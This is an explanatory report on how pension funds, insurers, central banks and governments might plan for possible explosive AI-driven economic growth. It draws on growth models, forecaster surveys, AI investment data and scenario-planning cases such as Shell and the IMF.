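# How institutions should plan for low-probability explosive AI growth

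## What explosive AI growth would be and whom it would affect

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more in world or national output. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some economists and AI developers think AI could raise growth to explosive rates within years or decades. Most forecasters give this a small chance, but pension funds, insurers, central banks and governments make promises that could still be in force if it happens. Someone who joins a pension scheme at 25 in 2026 may still be drawing the pension in 2090.

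In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a call to prepare which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It does not offer a forecast. "We are driving in the fog," said Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist and one of the statement's organisers, as quoted in *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

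### Definitions and arithmetic

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold at 30% annual growth by asking whether the world economy could grow ten times faster than it has since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring inflation-adjusted world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out rebounds. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 85 the next year, the growth rate would be 42%, but output would still be lower than before the disaster.

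An economy growing at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2%, roughly the long-run rate of a rich country, that takes 35 years. At 30%, it takes 2.6 years. Five years of 30% growth would make an economy 3.7 times as large, which would take 66 years at 2%. Thirty years of it would make the economy about 2,600 times as large, so it is probably best to picture explosive growth as a burst lasting several years, which would still matter to anyone with a thirty-year contract.

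Transformative AI, a broader idea, means AI that can do most human work and has a large and lasting effect on living standards. It need not bring explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that case, growth reaches 15% a year, half the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An institution could therefore be in serious trouble well before growth became explosive.

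### Two ways AI could speed up growth

Economists have proposed two mechanisms. One runs through ordinary production. A firm can order more machines, but a country cannot order more people, and a machine without anyone to run it adds little. Labour is therefore the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens when machines can replace workers completely. Output becomes

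*Y* = *AK* + *BL*,

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* are the output of a unit of each. Capital can now drive growth alone, because part of each year's output goes into machines that produce the next year's output. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that machines turn out their own value in goods every year, that the economy reinvests 40% of this, and that a tenth of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year. If engineers also keep improving the machines, so that *A* rises, growth itself speeds up.

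Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computing hardware equal to a human brain cost about $15,000 per AI worker. In their model, at that cost, growth passes 30% once the economy saves about a fifth of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. But they had to assume software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, and their formula leaves out land, energy and permits. The calculation is good evidence that standard growth theory allows 30% growth, but much weaker evidence that such growth will happen.

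A historical argument also supports this mechanism. World growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, and Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), explains this by a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, since extra output can buy more of them.

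The other mechanism is research, including research on AI itself. Better AI helps find better algorithms, which make better AI. But ideas tend to get harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Trammell and Korinek discuss an estimate for the US economy in which a 1% improvement in technology enables enough research to add only another third of 1%. At that rate, the loop dies out if AI automates only research. For software, however, they cite an estimate above one for the same ratio, so the loop could sustain itself there.

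In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Their rough figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which is below the threshold but has been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

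The effects of a self-sustaining loop within AI research would still have to spread to the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere sends growth towards infinity within six years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible but expects the tasks AI cannot yet do to slow it.

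Neither mechanism determines who gets the money. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet wages may rise or fall, because a small share of a huge output can still be a large sum. If an economy grows to 3.7 times its size with the same number of workers, and labour's share of income drops from 60% to 20%, the average wage rises by about a quarter. If the share drops to 12% instead, the average wage falls by about a quarter. A fairly small difference in labour's share can therefore determine whether most people would welcome the boom.

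### What the four institutions promise

A traditional pension fund promises its members an income from retirement until death, often linked to prices or to past pay. For someone who joins at 25 and dies at 90, the promise lasts 65 years. Some newer funds promise no particular amount, so their members carry the risk.

An insurer promises to pay if a stated event happens. Car and home policies usually last a year, after which the insurer can change the price. Life insurance and annuities (which pay an income for life in return for a lump sum) can bind the insurer for thirty years or more.

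A central bank promises stable prices, which in many countries means inflation near 2%, and it generally aims to return inflation to target within two or three years of a miss. It also commits, with no end date, to lending to sound banks in a panic.

Governments promise to repay bonds with terms of up to thirty years and to provide pensions, health care and unemployment support for generations. They pay for much of this by taxing wages. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could erode that tax base while raising the need for social spending.

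How much an institution must set aside today for a payment decades away depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that pays 5% when people expect 3% inflation has a real rate of about 2%. To pay out $100 of today's purchasing power in thirty years, an institution has to set aside $55 now if the real rate is 2%, $13 if it is 7%, and the full $100 if it is 0%. Economists disagree about whether AI would raise or lower the real rate.

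An institution can protect itself with a hedge, which is an asset or contract that pays most when its holder is worst off. Fire insurance is a hedge for a homeowner. Shares in AI firms might be one for a pension fund whose members could lose their jobs to AI, provided those firms are the ones that profit.

### Known risks, tail scenarios and deep uncertainty

A car insurer faces a known risk because its records on millions of drivers let it predict the year's total crashes well, even though it cannot tell which drivers will crash. A tail scenario is an outcome that people judge unlikely but would have very large consequences, such as a fire that destroys a family's house. A tail scenario can also be a known risk, since insurers have good records on house fires too.

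Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Parents face it when they choose schooling to prepare a five-year-old for working life. They do not know what jobs will exist in 2060 or how likely the possibilities are, and they may not agree on what would count as a good life.

Explosive growth is a tail scenario under deep uncertainty, which includes disagreement over models. For example, two models that Korinek helped to write in 2026 give very different results. In the one with Davidson, automated research can make growth explosive within six years. In the one for Anthropic's institute, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme case. The two results are compatible, because Korinek and colleagues say that the second model leaves out important feedback and probably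 gives a lower bound. But a pension trustee who consulted only one of the papers would get a very different answer depending on which one it was.

The probabilities are just as uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but cautioned against confidence in that figure. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. Even people who agreed on every number could disagree about how to value the outcomes, such as whether a boom with falling wages would be a success.

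### Three illustrative cases

Three cases will serve to compare plans. They are invented, and nobody should read them as forecasts or as equally likely.

In the **shared boom**, growth reaches 30% a year, wages rise too, and long-term real interest rates rise from 2% to 7% as markets come to expect the growth. Most people could benefit even if wages grew more slowly than output, but a life insurer could fail. A bond that pays a single inflation-proof sum in thirty years loses about three quarters of its value when the real rate goes from 2% to 7%. The insurer's obligations also fall in value, so it may look sound on paper. But many customers can cash in their policies for an amount fixed by contract, and they would have good reason to do so and reinvest at 7%. The insurer would then have to sell its bonds at a heavy loss to pay them. A central bank that kept its policy rate at a level suited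 to the old economy would feed inflation, because that rate would now be far too low. Heavily indebted governments might also suffer for a while, since real rates can rise before the growth arrives, as Barhoumi and colleagues point out.

In the **concentrated boom**, growth also reaches 30%, but wages fall by a quarter, the owners of AI firms take the gains, and safe real interest rates fall from 2% to 0%. After five years, labour's share of income would have dropped from 60% to about 12%, far below the 45% that Korinek and colleagues' extreme case reaches by 2030. Government borrowing would get cheaper, but a quarter of the wage-tax base would disappear just as more people needed support. The economy would still have plenty of income to tax, though much of it may belong to a few firms, perhaps in another country. A pension fund without AI shares or long-term bonds would also suffer, since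 it would need $100 today, instead of $55, to cover a $100 payment due in thirty years, and its wage-based contributions would shrink.

In the **no boom** case, growth stays near 2% and AI shares lose half their value. Jones's February 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* include a "business as usual" scenario that shows how growth could stay near 2% even if AI works. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not lift US growth above that rate, and AI may only be the latest invention to keep it from slowing. A pension fund that prepared too eagerly for a boom, with 30% of its money in AI shares, would lose 15% of its assets while owing its members as much as before.

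An institution that bets heavily on one case is exposed to another. AI shares help it in the concentrated boom but hurt it if there is no boom. The thirty-year bond loses three quarters of its value in the shared boom but, if the borrower is safe, gains about 80% in the concentrated one.

### Four ways to plan

An institution can plan on the central forecast, the path it thinks most likely, and rely on general resilience, such as spare capital and low debt, to absorb surprises. It can plan by scenarios, working out in detail what it would do in a few very different futures, as the IMF did at a workshop in December 2025. It can use robust decision making, which tests strategies against many possible futures to find one that performs acceptably in most of them. Or it can buy real options, spending a little now so that it can take or expand an action later, when it knows more.

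## How likely it is, and the case for planning on the central forecast

The case for planning on the central forecast starts from the long record of US growth near 2%. For other outcomes, it relies on general resilience, which includes spare capital, low debt, ready cash and contracts that the institution can revise. These also help in recessions, pandemics and banking crises, so a board can approve them whatever it believes about AI. More specific preparations, such as buying thirty-year bonds, are easier to get wrong because they can backfire if the boom differs from the one the institution expected.

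Planning on the central forecast is good advice only if explosive growth is very unlikely or would come slowly enough for institutions to adapt along the way.

### Weak links

Most production takes many tasks, and a shortage in one holds up the rest. A hospital with free, instant diagnoses would still need nurses and operating theatres, so it could not treat many more patients. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model on such "weak links". If AI makes a group of tasks unlimited and free, output in their model rises by a factor of

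(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)),

where *s* is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value below 1 means that the economy cannot do without any task.

At *σ* = 0.5, making the output of a small group of tasks unlimited and free would raise GDP by roughly those tasks' share of it. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. That would raise output by 50% at *σ* = 0.5 but by only 18% at 0.3, the value they prefer. Spread over a decade, an 18% gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

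These are one-off gains. Lasting growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti explain past growth the same way, calculating that about 87% of productivity growth in US business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

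They then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation, and simulate a slow and a fast case. If machines keep gaining on workers at the pace seen in US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In May 2026, Jones gave newer figures for the fast case of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means the model has left out some physical limit, but growth would pass 30% before income reached that point.

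Even the fast case would give years of warning. A one-equation approximation in the paper's appendix implies that growth reaches 15% six or seven years before the blow-up, and 30% three or four years before it. A central bank could do a great deal in that time, but a life insurer that had already sold thirty-year policies could do much less because it cannot change their price.

The value of *σ* is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. By a rule of thumb in Jones and Tonetti's paper, raising *σ* from 0.3 to 0.5 would eventually make growth explode even at the historical pace of automation, but not for more than a century. Over a thirty-year planning horizon, the pace of automation probably matters more than *σ*.

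Critics think Jones and Tonetti have that pace wrong. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads innovation across all tasks, when firms have strong reason to aim it at the bottlenecks. Coey also objects that the model leaves out digital workers, who could relieve the shortage of human ones, but admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

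Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical human at general work around 2030. Once no essential task needs a person, the slow improvement of human labour no longer limits the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and calming dementia patients at night for at least several decades. The two forecasts therefore differ mostly because they assume different dates for when robots can do such work cheaply. The post's evidence is mainly research on robot dexterity and an extrapolation from tests of cognitive work, which is weak support for a date as early as 2030.

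Weak links may also allow AI to cause harm long before it raises growth much. Jones points out that breaking one link in a chain can be very damaging, so someone could use an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system. General resilience would help against such attacks whether or not growth accelerated.

### Who would buy the output

Even if AI clears the technical bottlenecks, someone still has to buy what the machines make. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, which would shrink the consumer market and reduce the returns to further AI innovation.

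As an illustration, suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners of capital spend 40%. When workers receive 60% of all income, households spend 70% of it. When workers receive 20%, households spend only 50%, and investment has to absorb the other half. But firms invest to sell things, and consumers are buying a shrinking share of what the economy can make. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), firms that see this coming may find it unprofitable to automate the next task, and productivity then stalls for lack of customers.

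Policy could ease this constraint. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that a central bank can turn an AI slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, though with difficulty. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, concludes that output would shrink only under unrealistic conditions, but that weak demand could keep growth at the low end of current forecasts.

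The demand argument lowers the probability of explosive growth but doesn't make wages any safer, because demand limits growth only after workers' share of income has fallen. A government could correctly forecast 2% growth and still lose much of its wage-tax base.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% over that period, so the respondents expected AI to add to growth.

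The respondents also forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while costing no more than they do, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. The table shows forecasts for average annual growth in 2045–2049, with the two AI groups combined.

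| Group | Median growth forecast | Median if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

These probabilities are low, and 10% growth is only a third of the rate that counts as explosive. Economists put the chance of the economy shrinking over those five years at 7.2%, about eight times the chance they gave to growth above 10%, so a board that accepted these odds would build its buffers for a slump.

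But the survey measured the far tail poorly. Respondents gave three forecasts for growth: a middle one, a low one that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high one that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Karger and colleagues then fitted a bell curve to each person's answers. Someone who expected 3.5% growth but saw a 2% chance of 30% growth could not report that chance, and the bell curve would have put it at practically zero. The survey's screens also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey.

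Economists expect more disruption to work than to growth. About 62% of American adults now work or look for work. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The economists' combined forecasts imply about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45% in that scenario, nearly three times the chance they give to growth above 10%. They expect labour's share of income to fall from 55% to 45%. An institution whose finances depend on wages therefore faces more risk from rapid AI progress than the growth forecasts suggest.

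The groups differed more on remedies. About 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers. Only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which AI scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the variation, while disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may reflect different ideas of what "rapid" AI progress means, but the gap between the two figures is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. The economists who doubted that AI would transform growth mostly cited slow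 adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, look at corporate investment rather than opinions. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

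They assume that firms build until the last data centre only just pays for itself. They estimate that the five firms had $620 billion of AI equipment before the boom, assuming that a quarter of it wore out each year and that the firms' annual spending of $155 billion was just enough to replace it. In their model, the stock worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity rises to 2.7 times its earlier level, the firms want about $1,670 billion of equipment. The expansion costs about $1,050 billion, and replacing worn-out equipment from 2024 to 2027 costs another $1,400 billion. Together these match the roughly $2,450 billion that the firms have spent or are expected to spend, which would be too much if productivity rose by less.

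The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this jump alone adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. That is a little over one point a year, which would bring growth close to the 3.3% that the surveyed economists expected for the late 2020s if AI progress was rapid. Wachter and Wachter get higher figures by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both arrive, GDP gains an extra 58 points by 2030 according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. Even 58 points over four years is only about 12% a year. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it, so the high scenarios are best read as illustrations.

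For the years after 2030, they use share prices to infer a 4% yearly chance of a further jump in AI productivity. Large US companies pay dividends of only about 1% of their share prices, so investors who require a real return of 8% must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth on average. This calculation attributes all of the growth to AI, and if investors require only 6%, the implied chance falls to about 3% a year. Over thirty years, a 4% yearly chance makes at least one more jump more likely than not, but one jump in AI productivity would fall far short of producing 30% growth in the whole economy.

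The main weakness is that the firms may be overinvesting. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies a productivity jump that managers believe in but that may not have happened. In the late 1990s, telecoms firms laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Firms may also be racing for a market that only a few of them can win, in which case their combined spending is too high even if each has a sensible plan. Wachter and Wachter respond that each firm's spending implies a large jump even if that firm expects to be the sole survivor, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This addresses part of the racing problem, but not the possibility that all five firms are wrong about the technology. Also, when they wrote, about three quarters of the spending in the calculation came from forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027.

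*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, adds that the firms will have to borrow more to keep building and that share prices have run far ahead of what debt markets imply. The investment surge is therefore evidence for two tails. It makes a large productivity gain more believable, but it also raises the cost if no boom comes, because much of that equipment would never earn back its price.

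### Why faster AI does not settle the question

AI has improved quickly since the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

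In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI already seems to be past that point, at least on software, though METR's tasks have checkable answers, which real jobs often lack. If economists ruled out slow progress and kept their other odds in proportion, the chance they give to rapid progress would rise from 14% to 23%.

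Their growth forecasts would hardly change even if they were certain of rapid progress. Their median forecast for the late 2040s would be 3.5%, and they would put the chance of growth above 10% at 5%. In February 2026, Karger and colleagues found that members of a separate panel thought rapid progress more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

Economists could be wrong about this, but METR's measurements cannot show that they are. The tests are mostly of software work, and even making software free would add little to output if the weak-links model is right. Growth also depends on how widely firms use AI, how much it saves on each task and whether robots can do physical work. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. They note that the small effects on jobs so far fit both modest change and the start of extreme change. A calm economy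 in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay ordinary.

### What loss would justify preparing

A preparation is worthwhile, on average, if it costs less than the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would prevent. At a 1% chance, each dollar spent has to prevent a loss of $100. At 5% it has to prevent $20, and at 15% about $7. The chance here is for the whole period the preparation lasts, and the cost includes every year's payments.

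For example, a pension fund with $10 billion could spend $10 million in total preparing for the concentrated boom. The last column of the table uses a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income.

| Chance of the concentrated boom | Loss the $10 million must prevent | The same, if members' incomes have fallen by a quarter |
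|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $750 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $150 million |
| 15% | $67 million | $50 million |

Such a fund could lose well over $1 billion. If it owed all its pensions in thirty years and held no long-term bonds, a fall in real interest rates from 2% to 0% would leave it about $8 billion short. Preparations that removed an eighth of that gap would be worth spending $10 million on, even if the chance of the loss were 1%. No ordinary buffer would cover an $8 billion gap, which is the most serious problem with relying on general resilience alone.

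The table gives the chance of the concentrated boom, which must be smaller than the chance of explosive growth of any kind. Any loss the preparation causes in the other cases is also part of its cost. In the shared boom, the income assumption has the opposite effect. If members' incomes have doubled, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them, so the preparation has to prevent twice the loss to justify its cost.

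The survey's economists would put the chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s at about 1%, or 5% if they were sure of rapid AI progress. A 15% chance is higher than even the AI experts' estimate under rapid progress, though far below the 50% that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for explosive growth this century. At 1%, a board can defend only low-cost measures against ruinous losses. To break even, spending 1% of the fund's assets, or $100 million, would have to prevent a loss of $10 billion, the fund's entire assets. At 15%, the same spending would have to prevent a loss of about $670 million, or 7% of its assets.

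## The case for scenario planning

A board needs to know how much its institution could lose before it can judge what a preparation is worth. A central forecast of 2% growth gives the board little reason to estimate those losses, whereas scenario planning requires it to estimate them in several very different futures.

Scenario planning is cheap. Suppose an exercise costs a $10 billion pension fund $100,000, mostly in staff time, and the concentrated boom has a 1% chance of happening. The exercise breaks even on average if it saves the fund $10 million in that boom, a thousandth of its assets. But it saves nothing unless someone acts on it, and getting people to act has been difficult ever since companies started using the method.

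### How to build scenarios

Planners begin by separating what is nearly certain from what is uncertain. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), an account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, calls the near-certainties "predetermined elements". For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days. For a pension fund, these elements include most of its future pensioners, since almost everyone who will retire in 2046 is already working.

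Next, planners choose the uncertainties that matter most. In a common version of the method, they choose two, consider both extremes of each, and combine them into four futures. A pension fund might choose growth and wages.

| | Wages rise | Wages fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth reaches 30%** | Shared boom | Concentrated boom |
| **Growth stays near 2%** | No boom | AI takes over much paid work, but output grows slowly |

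Someone worried about explosive growth could easily miss the bottom-right future, which would follow if workers lost income to AI and weak consumer demand then held growth down.

Planners also need to work out what must have happened to produce each future, a step that Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) call backcasting in *A Better Crystal Ball*. This helps expose contradictions, such as 30% growth in a country that has built no new power stations.

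The planners then estimate what the institution would owe in each future, what its assets would be worth and who would want money from it. They look for actions that would help in several futures, and for early signs that one of those futures is approaching.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Shell is the best-known example of successful scenario planning. From 1965 it planned with six-year forecasts that assumed steady expansion. Longer-range studies soon suggested that the expansion could not last and the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers.

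Wack's team wrote its first full set of scenarios in 1971. One continued the old forecasts. The others varied the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, world economic growth, and the use of coal and nuclear power. Shell's managers were used to risking millions on drilling, but they could not use these scenarios because they listed obvious uncertainties and gave no basis for judging them.

So the planners studied the oil-producing countries one by one. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the late 1970s, giving it good reason to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. A disruption now looked close to certain, although its date and severity were still uncertain.

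In September 1972, the planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In one, the disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other described what would have to happen to avoid a disruption. One version, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for foreign consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Managers who expected business as usual could now see that they had been relying on all three.

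Even so, Wack reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The planners tried again in 1973 with scenarios designed around managers' concerns. They also considered how much Shell would regret its preparations if the shock came five or fifteen years late. In decision theory, a strategy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available strategy would have done.

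The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed. Wack writes that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is hard to tell how much the scenarios had achieved by themselves.

Shell's experience shows that a large company can see a break with the past coming and start to prepare without knowing the date. It is weaker evidence that scenarios beat forecasts, because the longer-range studies had reached the main conclusion before Shell adopted scenario planning. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, Shell's rival BP had also foreseen tighter supply in a study. Wack puts no figure on what the scenarios earned or saved, and companies whose scenarios missed have little reason to write about them. The scenarios were also partly a tool of persuasion. According to the same history,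 Shell shared the early ones with British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation.

Planners also have less data on AI than Wack's team had on oil. His team had estimates of each country's oil reserves and pumping capacity. Nobody has comparable figures for how quickly firms will hand work over to AI, so more of the future will probably stay uncertain however carefully planners study it.

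### The IMF exercise

The IMF applied the method to AI in December 2025, using scenarios developed with the Windfall Trust. About 50 people took part, roughly two thirds of them IMF staff and the rest outside economists and AI experts. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the participants split into six groups and spent a day on two scenarios for the next five years.

Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and be able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than economists' median forecasts. The scenarios differed in how quickly people adopted the technology. In the gradual one, regulation, job protection, public hostility and infrastructure shortages slow AI down. In 2027 investors lose faith in the returns, which hurts the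 firms that borrowed to build data centres. In the runaway scenario, few rules restrict AI, robots build more robots, and some firms have no employees at all.

In the first session, participants assumed that governments changed nothing. They expected higher productivity and widespread job losses in both scenarios, with owners of capital taking a large share of the gains. In the gradual scenario, unions and licensing rules protect older workers, so younger ones bear more of the losses and some stop looking for work. In the runaway scenario, laid-off workers default on their debts, which strains banks with a lot of consumer lending. Participants could not say whether prices would rise or fall, because AI would expand supply and investment while unemployed people bought less.

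Participants in the second session discussed how governments would respond. They favoured better ways to tax investors' income and unusually large profits, and advised against blunt "robot taxes". Higher corporate taxes would recover only part of the lost revenue, since capital can move abroad. Benefits would have to expand quickly and reach people without a job. Central banks would find unemployment a poorer guide to whether the economy was overheating. During a financial panic, they might also have to lend to large non-bank financial firms, and supervisors would need data on who was exposed to AI companies.

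The most useful findings hold in both scenarios. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that many of the financial weaknesses could appear during the transition, well before the full gains arrive. A government can start collecting data on lenders' exposure to AI without first predicting how fast adoption will be.

But the exercise was better at finding problems than at measuring them. It gave no probabilities, so a finance ministry could not use it to decide how much to spend. It also did not estimate how much anyone's finances would change. Participants agreed that wage-tax revenue would shrink, but a ministry also needs to know whether the gap would be 1% of GDP or 10%.

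The scenarios also did not include one in which AI progress stalls. The 2027 market reckoning scenario covers part of that risk, but AI keeps improving afterwards, so preparations for powerful AI could still be useful. In a real stall, many of them would be wasted. Planners can leave out the event that matters most, as some financial stress tests have done.

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), did include a stall. In its "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data and progress flattens by late 2026. METR's measurements from November 2026 show the opposite, but a stall could still come later. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI shares crash while people keep using the tools, which is close to the no boom case.

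### Korinek's three scenarios

Korinek (2025) recommended that financial authorities plan for business as usual, for human-level AI in about ten years, and for human-level AI in one to five years. *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* was a June 2025 presentation to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. Human-level AI here means systems that can do essentially all economically valuable mental work. Korinek included the faster scenarios because leading AI executives and researchers were taking them seriously.

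Korinek then asked the audience to suppose they knew the fastest scenario was true, and to say what their organisations should do now. This is a good way to get a list of actions from people who would otherwise argue about the odds.

The presentation also listed signs of a take-off. First, money, chips, skilled people and energy would flow into AI. Later, science would speed up in other fields, mental work would lose value relative to physical work, and output and interest rates would rise.

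A pension fund most needs to know what will happen to wages and interest rates, and it cannot work that out from a date for human-level AI alone. Korinek warned of lower wages and surging interest rates, with defaults by households, firms and governments. A fund that tested only this scenario would miss the concentrated boom. It would do better to split its fastest scenario into one with rising rates and one with falling rates.

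### Whether scenarios change decisions

There is little evidence on whether scenario planning works. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managerial judgement, all with students.

Two studies of how scenarios affect people's confidence reached opposite results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident, though his study had no control group. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts than a control group.

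In the third and more encouraging study, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning made them less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Scenario planning also improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions.

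A 2001 study of real firms by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But the link may exist because successful firms have more time and money for planning, and the study could not rule that out.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which transport executives, government planners and other experts judged investments in American freight infrastructure over a thirty-year horizon. In the first two, the experts changed 55% and 69% of their judgements after seeing several scenarios, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. In the third, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. They picked the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time afterwards.

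The shift towards flexibility is the most relevant result for an institution that might face explosive growth, but the workshops had no control group. The statistical test also treated the 351 choices in the third workshop as independent, even though the same 27 experts made all of them, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

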